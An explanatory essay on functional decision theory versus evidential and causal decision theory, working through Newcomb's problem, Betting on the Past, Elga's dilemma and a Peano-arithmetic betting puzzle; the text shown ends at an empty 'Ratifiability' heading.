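# How functional decision theory compares actions: switched outputs, proof-based agents and subjunctive dominance

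## What does functional decision theory tell an agent to compare?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should rationally choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Functional decision theory (FDT) competes in this field with two older theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out FDT at length in *Functional Decision Theory*. They hold that an agent should regard its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, its decision function, and should choose the output whose consequences would be best. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend the same theory in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds no consensus after decades of debate about which theory captures rational behaviour.

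### Options, states and expected utility

A decision problem starts from a list of options, the things the agent can do, and a list of states, the ways the world might be that matter for the payoff. Exactly one of the states is true. Each option paired with each state gives an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky and Soares write utilities in dollars, and the dollar payoffs below are also utilities. The agent also has a credence in each state, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1.

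An option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes him more likely to pass. Suppose passing is worth 100 to him, the effort of studying lowers his utility by 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 = 30.

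This sum should use the probability of the state *if* the agent takes the option. Decision theorists disagree about what that "if" means.

### One sum, three suppositions

Blackwell (2023), in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, describes EDT and several major versions of CDT as procedures with two steps. The agent supposes that it performs an act, which changes its credences in some characteristic way, and then works out the expected utility with the changed credences. FDT fits the same description, except that the agent supposes something about its decision function. Write V for the utility the agent ends up with, E for an expected value, Act for what the agent physically does, and F for the output of its decision function in the situation at hand. Leaving aside anything the agent has observed, the rules that Yudkowsky and Soares give come to this:

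- EDT: choose the option a with the highest E(V | Act = a).
- CDT: choose the option a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a)).
- FDT: choose the option a with the highest E(V | do(F = a)).

The bar in the EDT formula means "given that", as in ordinary probability theory. The agent treats its act as news and considers what else it would then expect. This changes its expectations about anything correlated with the act, whatever the reason for the correlation.

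The "do" in the CDT formula stands for an intervention. Judea Pearl developed the notation for causal models, in which a diagram of arrows shows what influences what. To evaluate do(Act = a), the agent sets the act to a, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. This breaks correlations between the act and things it does not influence. Sjölander describes the same operation as deleting the equation that normally determines the act and replacing the act with the constant a in the other equations.

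FDT keeps the intervention but applies it to the output of the agent's decision function. When the agent sets that output to a, everything that depends on it changes too: the agent's own act, the acts of any copy, and the forecasts of anyone who has worked out what the function does. The diagram therefore needs arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well as causal ones. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has such a diagram, and they call constructing one perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They also concede that a fixed function cannot give a different output on the same input, and that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such impossible suppositions.

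In everyday problems, where the agent's act correlates only with things it brings about, the formulas give the same number whether the agent conditions on the act, intervenes on it, or intervenes on the function behind it. They give different numbers when something correlates with the act but is not an effect of it. Problems usually create such a correlation by including a predictor or a copy of the agent.

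### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known problem of this kind in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). By the time the agent chooses, a predictor whose forecasts have been right 99% of the time has left, having put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

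| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares work the problem for three agents: Eve, who follows EDT, Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT.

Eve treats her choice as evidence about what is in box B. Given that she takes one box, box B is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, box B is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. (The paper gives $999,000 for one-boxing here, apparently by mistake, since it gives $990,000 for the same calculation in Fiona's case.) The calculation works only if Eve gives each option some probability beforehand. If she were already certain that she would two-box, she would have no conditional probability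 for one-boxing, and she would take both.

Carl evaluates each option by intervening on his act. His act doesn't causally affect the contents of box B, so his credence p that the box is full is the same whether he supposes he takes one box or both. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so he takes both boxes. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so Carl usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

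Fiona intervenes on the output of her decision function. The predictor made the forecast by working out how Fiona decides, so the forecast varies with that output. Box B is full with probability 0.99 if the function outputs "one box" and 0.01 if it outputs "both boxes". Her expected values are 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, the same as Eve's, so she takes one box.

Once Fiona has seen that FDT recommends one-boxing, she is 99% sure that box B is full, yet she still leaves the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that, to work out what would happen if she took both boxes, she imagines her decision function giving the output "both boxes". In that scenario the box is probably empty, however confident she is that it is in fact full. She does not think that her choice sends a signal into the past. She only refuses to imagine her act changing while the output of the function that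 produces it stays the same.

Causal decision theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality and that one-boxing is irrational even if one-boxers prosper. They maintain this even if the predictor is infallible, arguing that someone who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor pays for a predicted act regardless of how the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the problem is rigged, but it doesn't answer the point about the extra $1,000. That point assumes that the contents of the box are held fixed, and the two sides disagree about whether to hold them fixed. Sjölander complains that authors in both camps claim the right verdict without defining what it is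 for a theory to perform well.

### A twin and a lesion

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way, and neither can influence the other. The payoffs match the table above, with "cooperate" in place of "take box B only" and "the twin cooperates" in place of "box B full". The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

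With a perfect twin, an EDT agent expects $1,000,000 given that she cooperates and $1,000 given that she defects, so she cooperates. A CDT agent assigns some probability q to her twin cooperating. Her own act does not alter q, and defecting is worth $1,000 more at any value of q, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent considers the single function that both she and her twin run. If it outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000; if it outputs "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that the twin may run only a close approximation of the agent's algorithm, and accepts that a full statement of FDT would need an account of similarity between algorithms.

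EDT and FDT have agreed on both problems so far, including the numbers, but they disagree on the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. With some renaming, Eve's and Carl's calculations are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Eve refrains because smoking would be strong evidence that she will get cancer. Carl smokes because his chance of cancer is the same either way. Fiona smokes too, because the lesion does not model her decision function, and changing the function's output would not change whether she has the lesion. Her diagram has an arrow from the function to her act but none from the function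 to the cancer.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the founders of CDT, had argued that no rational agent can consistently one-box and smoke, since in both problems a process that the agent's act cannot influence determines who gets the million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment to show that a predictor differs from a lesion even by causal standards. Carl, a CDT agent, would accept a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before the predictor made her forecast, because it would raise his chance of getting the million. He would decline a binding commitment not to smoke, because it would not improve his chance of survival.

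The smoking lesion is weak evidence against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers drop it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation to worry about. An EDT agent can also argue that she has already learned from her craving anything she could learn from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better case against EDT, which involves a blackmail letter. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor writes that she has sent the letter if and only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay her $1,000, or there are termites and the homeowner will not pay. Carl and Fiona refuse to pay, but Eve pays because paying would prove that her house is sound, even though it does nothing about termites.

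### Dependence and dominance

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation that holds between Fiona's output and the forecast but not between her output and the lesion. A fact subjunctively depends on the agent's output if it would be different were the output different, whether for causal or logical reasons. They explain it with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but both displays depend on the same sum. Subjunctive dependence also includes ordinary causal dependence, such as when a scribe in Paris copies down what her calculator shows. It does not include coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the buyer in Paris chosen a green one.

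This relation matters for dominance arguments, which seem to need no probabilities. One option dominates another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in either column of the table, and Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected utility. But the idle student's bad argument was also a dominance argument. Blackwell shows what goes wrong with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. A driver parks in a rough neighbourhood, and a man offers to "protect" the car for $10. Drivers who pay find their cars intact, while those who refuse find a smashed windshield that costs $400 to replace.

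| | Windshield broken | Windshield intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$410 | −$10 |
| Refuse | −$400 | $0 |

A driver who refuses loses $400, while a driver who pays loses $10. Refusing still dominates paying, because it is $10 better in each column. But the "broken" column compares refusing with paying and having the windshield smashed anyway, which does not happen to people who pay. All three theories recommend paying here, because refusing causes the smashing.

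Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the choice, and each theory defines independence differently. EDT requires each state to have the same probability given either option. CDT requires that the choice not causally influence the states. FDT requires that the states not subjunctively depend on the agent's output, and dominance over such states is *subjunctive dominance*. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a dominance principle of this kind, though not by that name, in which the agent switches its output while holding the relevant dependencies constant. They say that FDT agents never take an action that this principle rules out.

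In Newcomb's problem, the states "full" and "empty" pass CDT's test but fail FDT's. Fiona can instead use "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", because in her model the output doesn't affect which of them holds. One-boxing then pays 1,000,000 if the forecast is right and 0 if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays 1,000 and 1,001,000. Neither option dominates, so Fiona has to weigh the states by their probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, which again gives expected payoffs of 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. If the predictor is infallible, only "the forecast is right" remains, and one-boxing pays more in that state. In the smoking lesion problem, "cancer" and "no cancer" pass FDT's test, so smoking subjunctively dominates refraining.

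Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance cannot decide between the theories. Each way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance, so someone who defends two-boxing by dominance is only restating CDT, just as someone who defended FDT by subjunctive dominance would only be restating FDT. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge a theory by how much utility its followers tend to obtain.

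### Programs and Peano arithmetic

So far, the decision function has been loosely described as something that a person shares with her twin or that a predictor models. It becomes exact when the agent is a computer program, because a program's output is a mathematical fact, like the value of 6288 + 1048, and one can ask whether a proof of it exists. That question is usually posed in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms start from zero and the operation of adding one, fix how addition and multiplication work, and include induction, which says that if something holds for zero, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number. The axioms don't mention programs, but one can code a program and each step of its run as numbers, so that "this program outputs 2" becomes a statement about whole numbers. "PA proves that this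 program outputs 2" means that a finite chain of logical steps leads from the axioms to that statement. If the program does stop and output 2, such a chain exists, since one can write out the run and check every step by arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931 implies that if PA is consistent, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in it. Whether PA proves a given statement still has a fixed yes-or-no answer, so a payoff can depend on it just as a payoff can depend on what is in a box.

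## What is the betting puzzle, and why does one bet seem to dominate the other?

In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed published a problem for CDT called Betting on the Past. Bob has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and Alice must take one of two bets he offers on P. In Bet 1 she risks $1 to win $10, and in Bet 2 she risks $10 to win $1.

| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
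| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Both bets are on the same proposition, P, and Bet 1 has far better odds, so Alice initially has no reason to consider Bet 2. Bob then reveals that P is the claim that the past state of the world causes her to take Bet 2 now. Alice is confident of determinism, the view that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes what happens at every other time. She is therefore confident that P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1.

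### Why CDT takes Bet 1 and EDT takes Bet 2

A CDT agent reasons that nothing she does now can affect the past, so her credence p in P stays the same whichever bet she supposes she takes. Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more for every value of p, so she takes it.

An EDT agent asks what she should expect given each bet. If she is certain of determinism, taking Bet 1 means that P is false and she loses $1, while taking Bet 2 means that P is true and she wins $1. So she takes Bet 2.

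The payoffs have the same structure as those in Newcomb's problem. Whichever bet Alice takes, she gets $11 more if P is true, just as someone facing the predictor gets $1,000,000 more if box B is full. Bet 1 adds $9 whether or not P is true, just as the transparent box adds $1,000 whether or not box B is full. But $9 is a much larger fraction of $11 than $1,000 is of $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore one-boxes even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, but takes Bet 2 only if the probability of P given Bet 2 exceeds its probability given Bet 1 by more than 9/11, or about 0.82. If Alice follows EDT and thinks the past matches her choice with probability 0.95 whichever bet she takes, Bet 2 has an expected value of $0.45 and Bet 1 has an expected value of −$0.45, so she takes Bet 2. If she puts the probability at 0.9, she prefers Bet 1.

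Newcomb's predictor can also make mistakes, so all four results are possible in that problem, whereas determinism rules out Alice winning $10 or losing $10. This difference may be why some philosophers who take both boxes still think Alice should take Bet 2. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb's problem supports CDT but agrees with Ahmed about the bets. He recasts the choice as raising an arm (Bet 1) or not raising it (Bet 2), and says that taking Bet 1 is like betting that you are not taking that bet.

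### The wording of P

The example is less clear than it looks, because much depends on exactly what P is. On Bob's wording, P is the claim that the past caused Alice to take Bet 2. Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that if the past caused her to take Bet 2, then she takes Bet 2. She can therefore make P false by taking Bet 1, so P is arguably within her causal control, and CDT also recommends Bet 2.

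P poses a problem for CDT only if it is about the past alone. Schwarz suggests something like a long list of possible states of the world 10,000 years ago, each of which would lead to Bet 2 under one specified system of laws. He has a similar worry about the payout. If Bob decides whether Alice has won by watching which bet she takes, her winnings depend on her act, and she should take Bet 2. One way to avoid this is to suppose that someone wrote down a perfect prediction a century ago, and that Bob pays according to the note.

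Ahmed's article uses another wording, which mentions the laws of "the actual world", and Schwarz thinks this also misleads. He compares it with a bet that everything is just as it actually is. This bet sounds impossible to lose, but someone who plans to take it can reason that if she had bet the other way, something would have been different from how it actually is, so she would have won the opposite bet. CDT then seems to advise betting against a logical truth. The mistake is to switch between two readings of "everything is just as it actually is". One is true however things turn out, so a bet on it is safe, but the other describes a single possible world in complete detail, and a bet on that is nearly always terrible.

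Schwarz no longer shares Ahmed's intuition once P is purely about the past. P is then in effect a prediction that Alice can't control, as in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz leans towards the dominant option, though he says his intuitions about the case are not strong. This seems a reasonable position for a two-boxer, and it makes Betting on the Past, taken alone, a weaker objection to CDT than it first appears.

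### Elga's dilemma

The harder problem for CDT comes from the laws of nature. Suppose determinism is true and Alice in fact takes Bet 2. To work out what would have happened if she had taken Bet 1, a CDT agent keeps the past as it was, so the imagined world has to break our laws. On David Lewis's standard account, which Kment sets out, that world matches ours until just before the choice, when a small "miracle" violates them slightly. Ahmed built a second example around this, in which the agent bets on the laws themselves. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, combines the two examples into a dilemma.

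In both of his cases, an agent decides whether to raise her hand. D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature, and her evidence makes D more likely than not.

- Betting on the laws: raising her hand endorses D, and leaving it down denies D. She gets 1 for endorsing a truth or denying a falsehood, and 0 otherwise.
- Newcomb on the past: H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large amount M if H is true, plus a small amount T if she leaves her hand down.

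It seems obvious that she should raise her hand in the first case, since she thinks D is probably true. In the second case, she can't influence what the world was like in 1900, and leaving her hand down is better by T whether or not H is true, so a causal decision theorist will want to say that she should leave it down. Elga proves that no theory of a very broad type can give both verdicts. The type includes every theory that follows Blackwell's two steps of supposing an act and then taking the expected utility, among them EDT and the main forms of CDT.

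The proof is short. Write r(X) for the agent's credence in X on the supposition that she raises her hand, and n(X) for her credence in X on the supposition that she does not. Then:

r(H) ≥ r(D) > n(not D) ≥ n(H)

The first inequality holds because, if she raises her hand and D is true, the state of the world in 1900 must have led to her raising it under D, which makes H true. The second restates the verdict that she should endorse D, since endorsing D is worth r(D) and denying it is worth n(not D). The third holds because H and D together entail that she raises her hand, so if she leaves it down and H is true, D must be false. Together, the three inequalities imply that r(H) is greater than n(H). In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth M × r(H), and leaving it down is worth M × n(H) + T. If M is large enough compared with T, she should raise her hand there too, which contradicts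 the second verdict.

Elga sees possible ways out, all with drawbacks. One is to reject the first verdict and say that a person's choice does influence what the laws of nature are. Another is to reject the second verdict using Cian Dorr's account of counterfactuals, on which the laws stay the same when we imagine a different act and the past is slightly different all the way back. Alice then takes Bet 2 in Ahmed's problem. Kment replies that rewording the bet brings the problem back. In the reworded bet, P is the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, and the world's actual state yesterday together necessitate that Alice takes Bet 2. If the laws stay fixed when Alice imagines acting differently, so does P, and Bet 1 is $9 better again.

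Another response is that dominance reasoning doesn't apply to such a case because the decision has no suitable set of states. James Joyce has pursued this response for a close relative of Newcomb on the past, and Elga gives an argument that supports it. Assume that the agent keeps the same credences in H and D whichever act she supposes. On the supposition that she raises her hand, D implies H, so her credence in D can't exceed her credence in H. On the supposition that she does not, D and H exclude each other, so the two credences can't add up to more than 1. Her credence in D is therefore at most 1/2, but the example started from evidence that makes D more likely than not. So an agent who is fairly confident of deterministic laws can't treat both the past and the laws as independent of her choice. Elga, a causal decision theorist, leaves the dilemma open and wishes he did not have to choose.

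### Two replies: Kment and Fusco

Kment argues that the dilemma arises because CDT agents don't hold fixed everything they know their decisions can't affect. Alice's decision doesn't affect the past or the laws. She knows it also doesn't affect the fact that, under the laws, she takes Bet 2 if P is true and Bet 1 if P is false. Yet when a CDT agent evaluates Bet 1, she gives probability p to winning $10, a result she is certain can't happen. Kment proposes that when an agent supposes an act, she should remain certain of anything that she is certain of and certain her decision doesn't affect. On this principle, Alice values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1.

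Under his full theory, she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect. Assuming those facts determine her act, she should use EDT, and assuming they don't, she should use CDT. Her overall evaluation is an average of the results from these two older theories, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks it is that those facts determine her act.

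An agent who is certain of determinism therefore always follows EDT, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Kment accepts that his view differs from orthodox CDT on some Newcomb cases, and he replaces CDT's dominance principle with a more restricted one. Many two-boxers will probably find this hard to accept, since their usual argument, that the money is already there or it isn't, involves no assumption about determinism.

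In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) tries to keep both verdicts that Elga showed to be in tension. Elga's proof calculates expected utilities in both cases from the same credences. Fusco argues that a CDT agent's credences can change while she deliberates, because leaning towards an act is evidence about what a predictor has forecast. If her payoffs differ between the two cases, she may lean different ways and end up with different credences.

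In Fusco's example, an agent lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can either stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the forecast was that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it was that the agent would go. The agent starts out 75% confident that the money is in Hoboken, so staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has an expected value of $3.75. On the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, she shifts towards whichever act currently looks better. She therefore leans towards staying, which makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and she ends up certain that she should stay.

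The same agent now faces a different problem. A second predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if and only if he predicted that she would stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. This is a small Newcomb problem, and a CDT agent takes the bus whatever her credences. She therefore stays in the first problem and goes in the second, starting from the same credences. Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that no single set of credences can support both choices when the agent does the final calculation. To show that CDT is mistaken, Elga would need to show that no agent can make both choices from the same *starting* credences, which is false.

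If the agent faces both predictors at once, the payoffs add together and neither town dominates the other, so a causal decision theorist is not committed in advance to either. If she starts with a credence of 0.25 that she will go to Secaucus, she will go there if she follows Skyrms's rule.

Fusco's reply seems to answer Elga's proof when the agent meets the two cases separately. But it doesn't help anyone who thinks Alice should take Bet 2. Bet 1 is $9 better at every credence in P, so a change in credence can't make a CDT agent reject it. As Alice settles on Bet 1, she only becomes more confident that she will lose $1.

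### The logical version

FDT's recommendation in Betting on the Past depends on how one draws the diagram. The state of the world 10,000 years ago is neither a copy of Alice nor a forecast about her. If the diagram has no arrow from her decision function to that state, P stays fixed and FDT agrees with CDT on Bet 1. But working out what that state leads to under the laws may involve working out what her decision function does. In that case, P depends on the function's output and FDT takes Bet 2. One contributor to *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a forum thread, says that some interpretations of logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT, give the supposedly wrong verdict in this problem. The contributor also finds the intuitive verdicts on such unusual problems much less obvious than others do.

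Betting on Logic is a version of the puzzle that removes the physics and is aimed directly at FDT. The agent is a program that stops and outputs either "Bet 1" or "Bet 2". The payoffs are the same, but P is the proposition that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the agent takes Bet 2.

| | P true (PA proves that the agent takes Bet 2) | P false (PA does not prove it) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10, cannot occur | −1, can occur |
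| Bet 2 | 1, can occur | −10, cannot occur |

Two of the cells can't occur, because PA proves the output of any program that stops. If the agent takes Bet 2, PA proves that it does, so P is true and the agent gets 1. If the agent takes Bet 1, PA proves that it takes Bet 1. As long as PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that the agent takes Bet 2, so P is false and the agent gets −1. In Betting on the Past, one could at least imagine Alice winning $10 through a small miracle, but here a payoff of 10 would require PA to prove something false about a short computation.

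The wording of P matters in this version too. If P were only the conditional "if the axioms of PA are true, the agent takes Bet 2", it would be equivalent, given that the axioms are true, to the claim that the agent takes Bet 2. The agent can make that claim true, so even CDT would recommend Bet 2. But P is about provability, and an act doesn't cause a proof to exist. A CDT agent who is unsure whether P is true therefore keeps the same credence in P whichever bet it considers, and takes Bet 1 because that bet pays 9 more in either column. An EDT agent who understands the table expects 1 given Bet 2 and −1 given Bet 1, so it takes Bet 2.

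The argument against FDT begins with a dominance principle that Yudkowsky and Soares accept, which is that an FDT agent never takes an option that another option subjunctively dominates. What PA proves follows from its axioms and the rules of logic, which nobody's choice affects. A CDT agent treats the past and the laws of nature as beyond its control. FDT has the same structure with logical dependence added, so an FDT agent should presumably treat the axioms of arithmetic the same way. If this is right, P doesn't subjunctively depend on the agent's output, and the two columns are proper states for a dominance argument. Bet 1 pays 10 rather than 1 if P is true, and −1 rather than −10 if P is false. It therefore subjunctively dominates Bet 2, and FDT must recommend it.

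Taking Bet 1 is excellent evidence that P is false. But a critic can say that this doesn't help FDT, because choosing an option for the evidence it provides is what EDT recommends, and FDT is supposed to be an alternative to EDT.

If the argument succeeds, an FDT agent is certain to lose 1, while an agent who takes Bet 2 is certain to win 1. Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily reply that the problem rewards irrationality, since they reject the same defence of two-boxing.

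FDT's defenders can reply that the theory recommends Bet 2, because the agent gets 1 by taking it and −1 by taking Bet 1. If the decision function outputs "Bet 2", PA proves that it does, and the agent gets 1. If the function outputs "Bet 1", PA doesn't prove that it outputs "Bet 2", and the agent gets −1. The dominance argument for Bet 1 relies on the payoffs of 10 and −10, which no agent can receive. On this view, the problem is very close to Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, because a proof of what the program outputs is a forecast that can't be wrong. Ignoring the link between forecast and output, they would say, is the mistake FDT's proponents accuse CDT of making.

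The critic will answer that this assumes the disputed claim that a theorem of PA depends on the agent's output as a predictor's forecast does. The two sides also disagree about whether to compare the −1 from switching to Bet 1 with the 1 the agent expects from Bet 2 or with the −10 Bet 2 would pay if P were false.

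## Should a switched choice be compared with the current expectation or with the other bet in the same state?

An agent that plans to take Bet 2, and knows that PA proves it will, expects to win 1. If it changed its output to Bet 1, P would be false and it would lose 1. If it compares that loss with the 1 it currently expects to win, it should stay with Bet 2. The critic who says that Bet 1 subjunctively dominates Bet 2 must instead compare the loss with the −10 that Bet 2 would pay if P were false.

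### The algebra of the two comparisons

A state-by-state comparison of the two bets holds P fixed. As in Alice's CDT calculation, Bet 1 is worth 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11p − 10, where p is the agent's credence in P, so Bet 1 is worth 9 more whatever p is. An agent certain of P compares 10 with 1, an agent certain that P is false compares −1 with −10, and an agent with credence 0.5 compares 4.5 with −4.5.

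In an output-by-output comparison, the agent values each bet in the state that would hold if that bet were its output. Bet 2 is then worth 1 and Bet 1 is worth −1, so Bet 2 is better by 2.

Both results come from one formula. Write p₁ for the probability of P if the decision function outputs Bet 1, and p₂ for its probability if the function outputs Bet 2. The advantage of Bet 2 over Bet 1 is then

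(11p₂ − 10) − (11p₁ − 1) = 11(p₂ − p₁) − 9.

If the output makes no difference to P, the first term is zero and Bet 2 is worse by 9. If the output settles P, the first term is 11 and Bet 2 is better by 2. The agent loses 9 by accepting Bob's worse odds and gains 11 from P being true. The disagreement is only about whether the agent may count the 11.

One can also split the change from the planned 1 to the −1 into two steps. If the bet changes first, while P stays true, the payoff rises from 1 to 10, then falls to −1 when P becomes false. If P becomes false first, the payoff falls from 1 to −10, then rises to −1 when the bet changes. In either order, the agent gains 9 from changing the bet, which is all the critic counts, and loses 11 from the change in P. The intermediate payoff, 10 or −10, is one that no agent can receive.

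It is therefore odd to cite the −10 against someone who is thinking about switching. The critic first lets the switch to Bet 1 make P false, and then asks what Bet 2 would pay with P still false. But if outputting Bet 1 would make P false, outputting Bet 2 would make it true, and Bet 2 would pay 1. Bet 2 would pay −10 only if P were false regardless of the output. The comparison with −10 assumes that P doesn't depend on the output, so it can't be a reason to believe that.

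The critic can leave out switching and compare the bets column by column in the table, noting that Bet 1 is better in each. This argument is tidier, but it still assumes that the columns are states that do not depend on the output.

The confusion comes partly from Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of dominance for FDT. They say one action dominates another if switching the algorithm's output to it is sometimes better, and never worse, than "sticking with" the other, but they don't specify how to value sticking with an action. Their example settles this for Newcomb's problem. They hold constant the fact that the forecast almost always matches the action, so the contents of box B change with the output, and they conclude that switching from one box to both makes the agent worse off. The corresponding fact about the bets is that PA proves whichever output the program gives. If that stays constant,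 switching from Bet 2 to Bet 1 takes the agent from 1 to −1.

The critic's comparison would also make FDT recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If Fiona's function output "both boxes", box B would be full with probability 0.01, and she would expect $11,000. Taking one box with that same probability would be worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so two-boxing would be better by $1,000, as it is for Carl. Nobody thinks FDT recommends two-boxing, so the critic must explain why P is unlike the predictor's forecast. The claim that the axioms of arithmetic are beyond anyone's control is meant to explain the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply as they do to two-boxers, that holding P fixed while switching the output is like imagining a working calculator displaying 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

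An agent might also be unsure who is right. Levinstein and Soares address this case in a note to *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The agent works out each option's value in every diagram it considers possible, then averages those values, weighted by its credence in each diagram. Suppose it has credence g in a diagram where P depends on its output, and credence 1 − g in one where P does not. Bet 2 is better by 2 in the first diagram and worse by 9 in the second, so its expected advantage is 2g − 9(1 − g) = 11g − 9. The agent should take Bet 2 only if g is above 9/11 (about 0.82). With these payoffs, an FDT agent who gives the critic a one-in-four chance of being right should therefore take Bet 1, even though it thinks the critic is probably wrong.

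### What FDT's formula ranks

For each action a, an FDT agent supposes that its decision function outputs a and calculates an expected utility, V_a. It then takes the action with the highest V_a, so it uses neither the current expectation nor the −10 as its standard of comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses to evaluate its options without believing them.

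For the bets, the procedure produces two numbers and picks the larger. If the diagram makes P depend on the output, the numbers are −1 and 1. The calculation doesn't use the agent's present expectation. Expected utility theory generally works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the recommended option as one whose utility equals or exceeds that of every other option. Subtracting the agent's present expectation from every V_a wouldn't change the ranking. The two bets would be worth −2 and 0 if that expectation were 1, and 0 and 2 if it were −1.

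So someone who defends Bet 2 by comparing −1 with the agent's current expectation of 1 gets the right answer for FDT, but for a slightly wrong reason. The 1 belongs in the comparison because it is the value of outputting Bet 2. The agent also currently expects 1, but only because its beliefs already reflect its plan and what follows from it.

An agent that is still deciding will have a different expectation. Suppose it understands the link between its output and P, and has credence b that it will take Bet 2. It then expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1, which is 0 if b is 1/2 and −1 if it is certain that it will take Bet 1. FDT assigns −1 to Bet 1 and 1 to Bet 2 for every value of b.

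Comparing a switched choice with the current expectation can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent has provisionally settled on Bet 2 but has not yet noticed that its plan bears on P. It gives P a probability of 0.5, so it expects 11 × 0.5 − 10 = −4.5 from its plan. It then correctly calculates that it would get −1 if it output Bet 1. Since −1 is better than −4.5, it switches and loses 1, when staying with Bet 2 would have won 1. It makes this mistake whenever its credence p in P is below 9/11, because 11p − 10 is then less than −1. The agent goes wrong because it takes the link between its output and P into account when valuing Bet 1 but not when valuing Bet 2. With more than two options, the test is even less reliable, since several options may beat the current expectation and only one of them may be best.

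### Ratifiability

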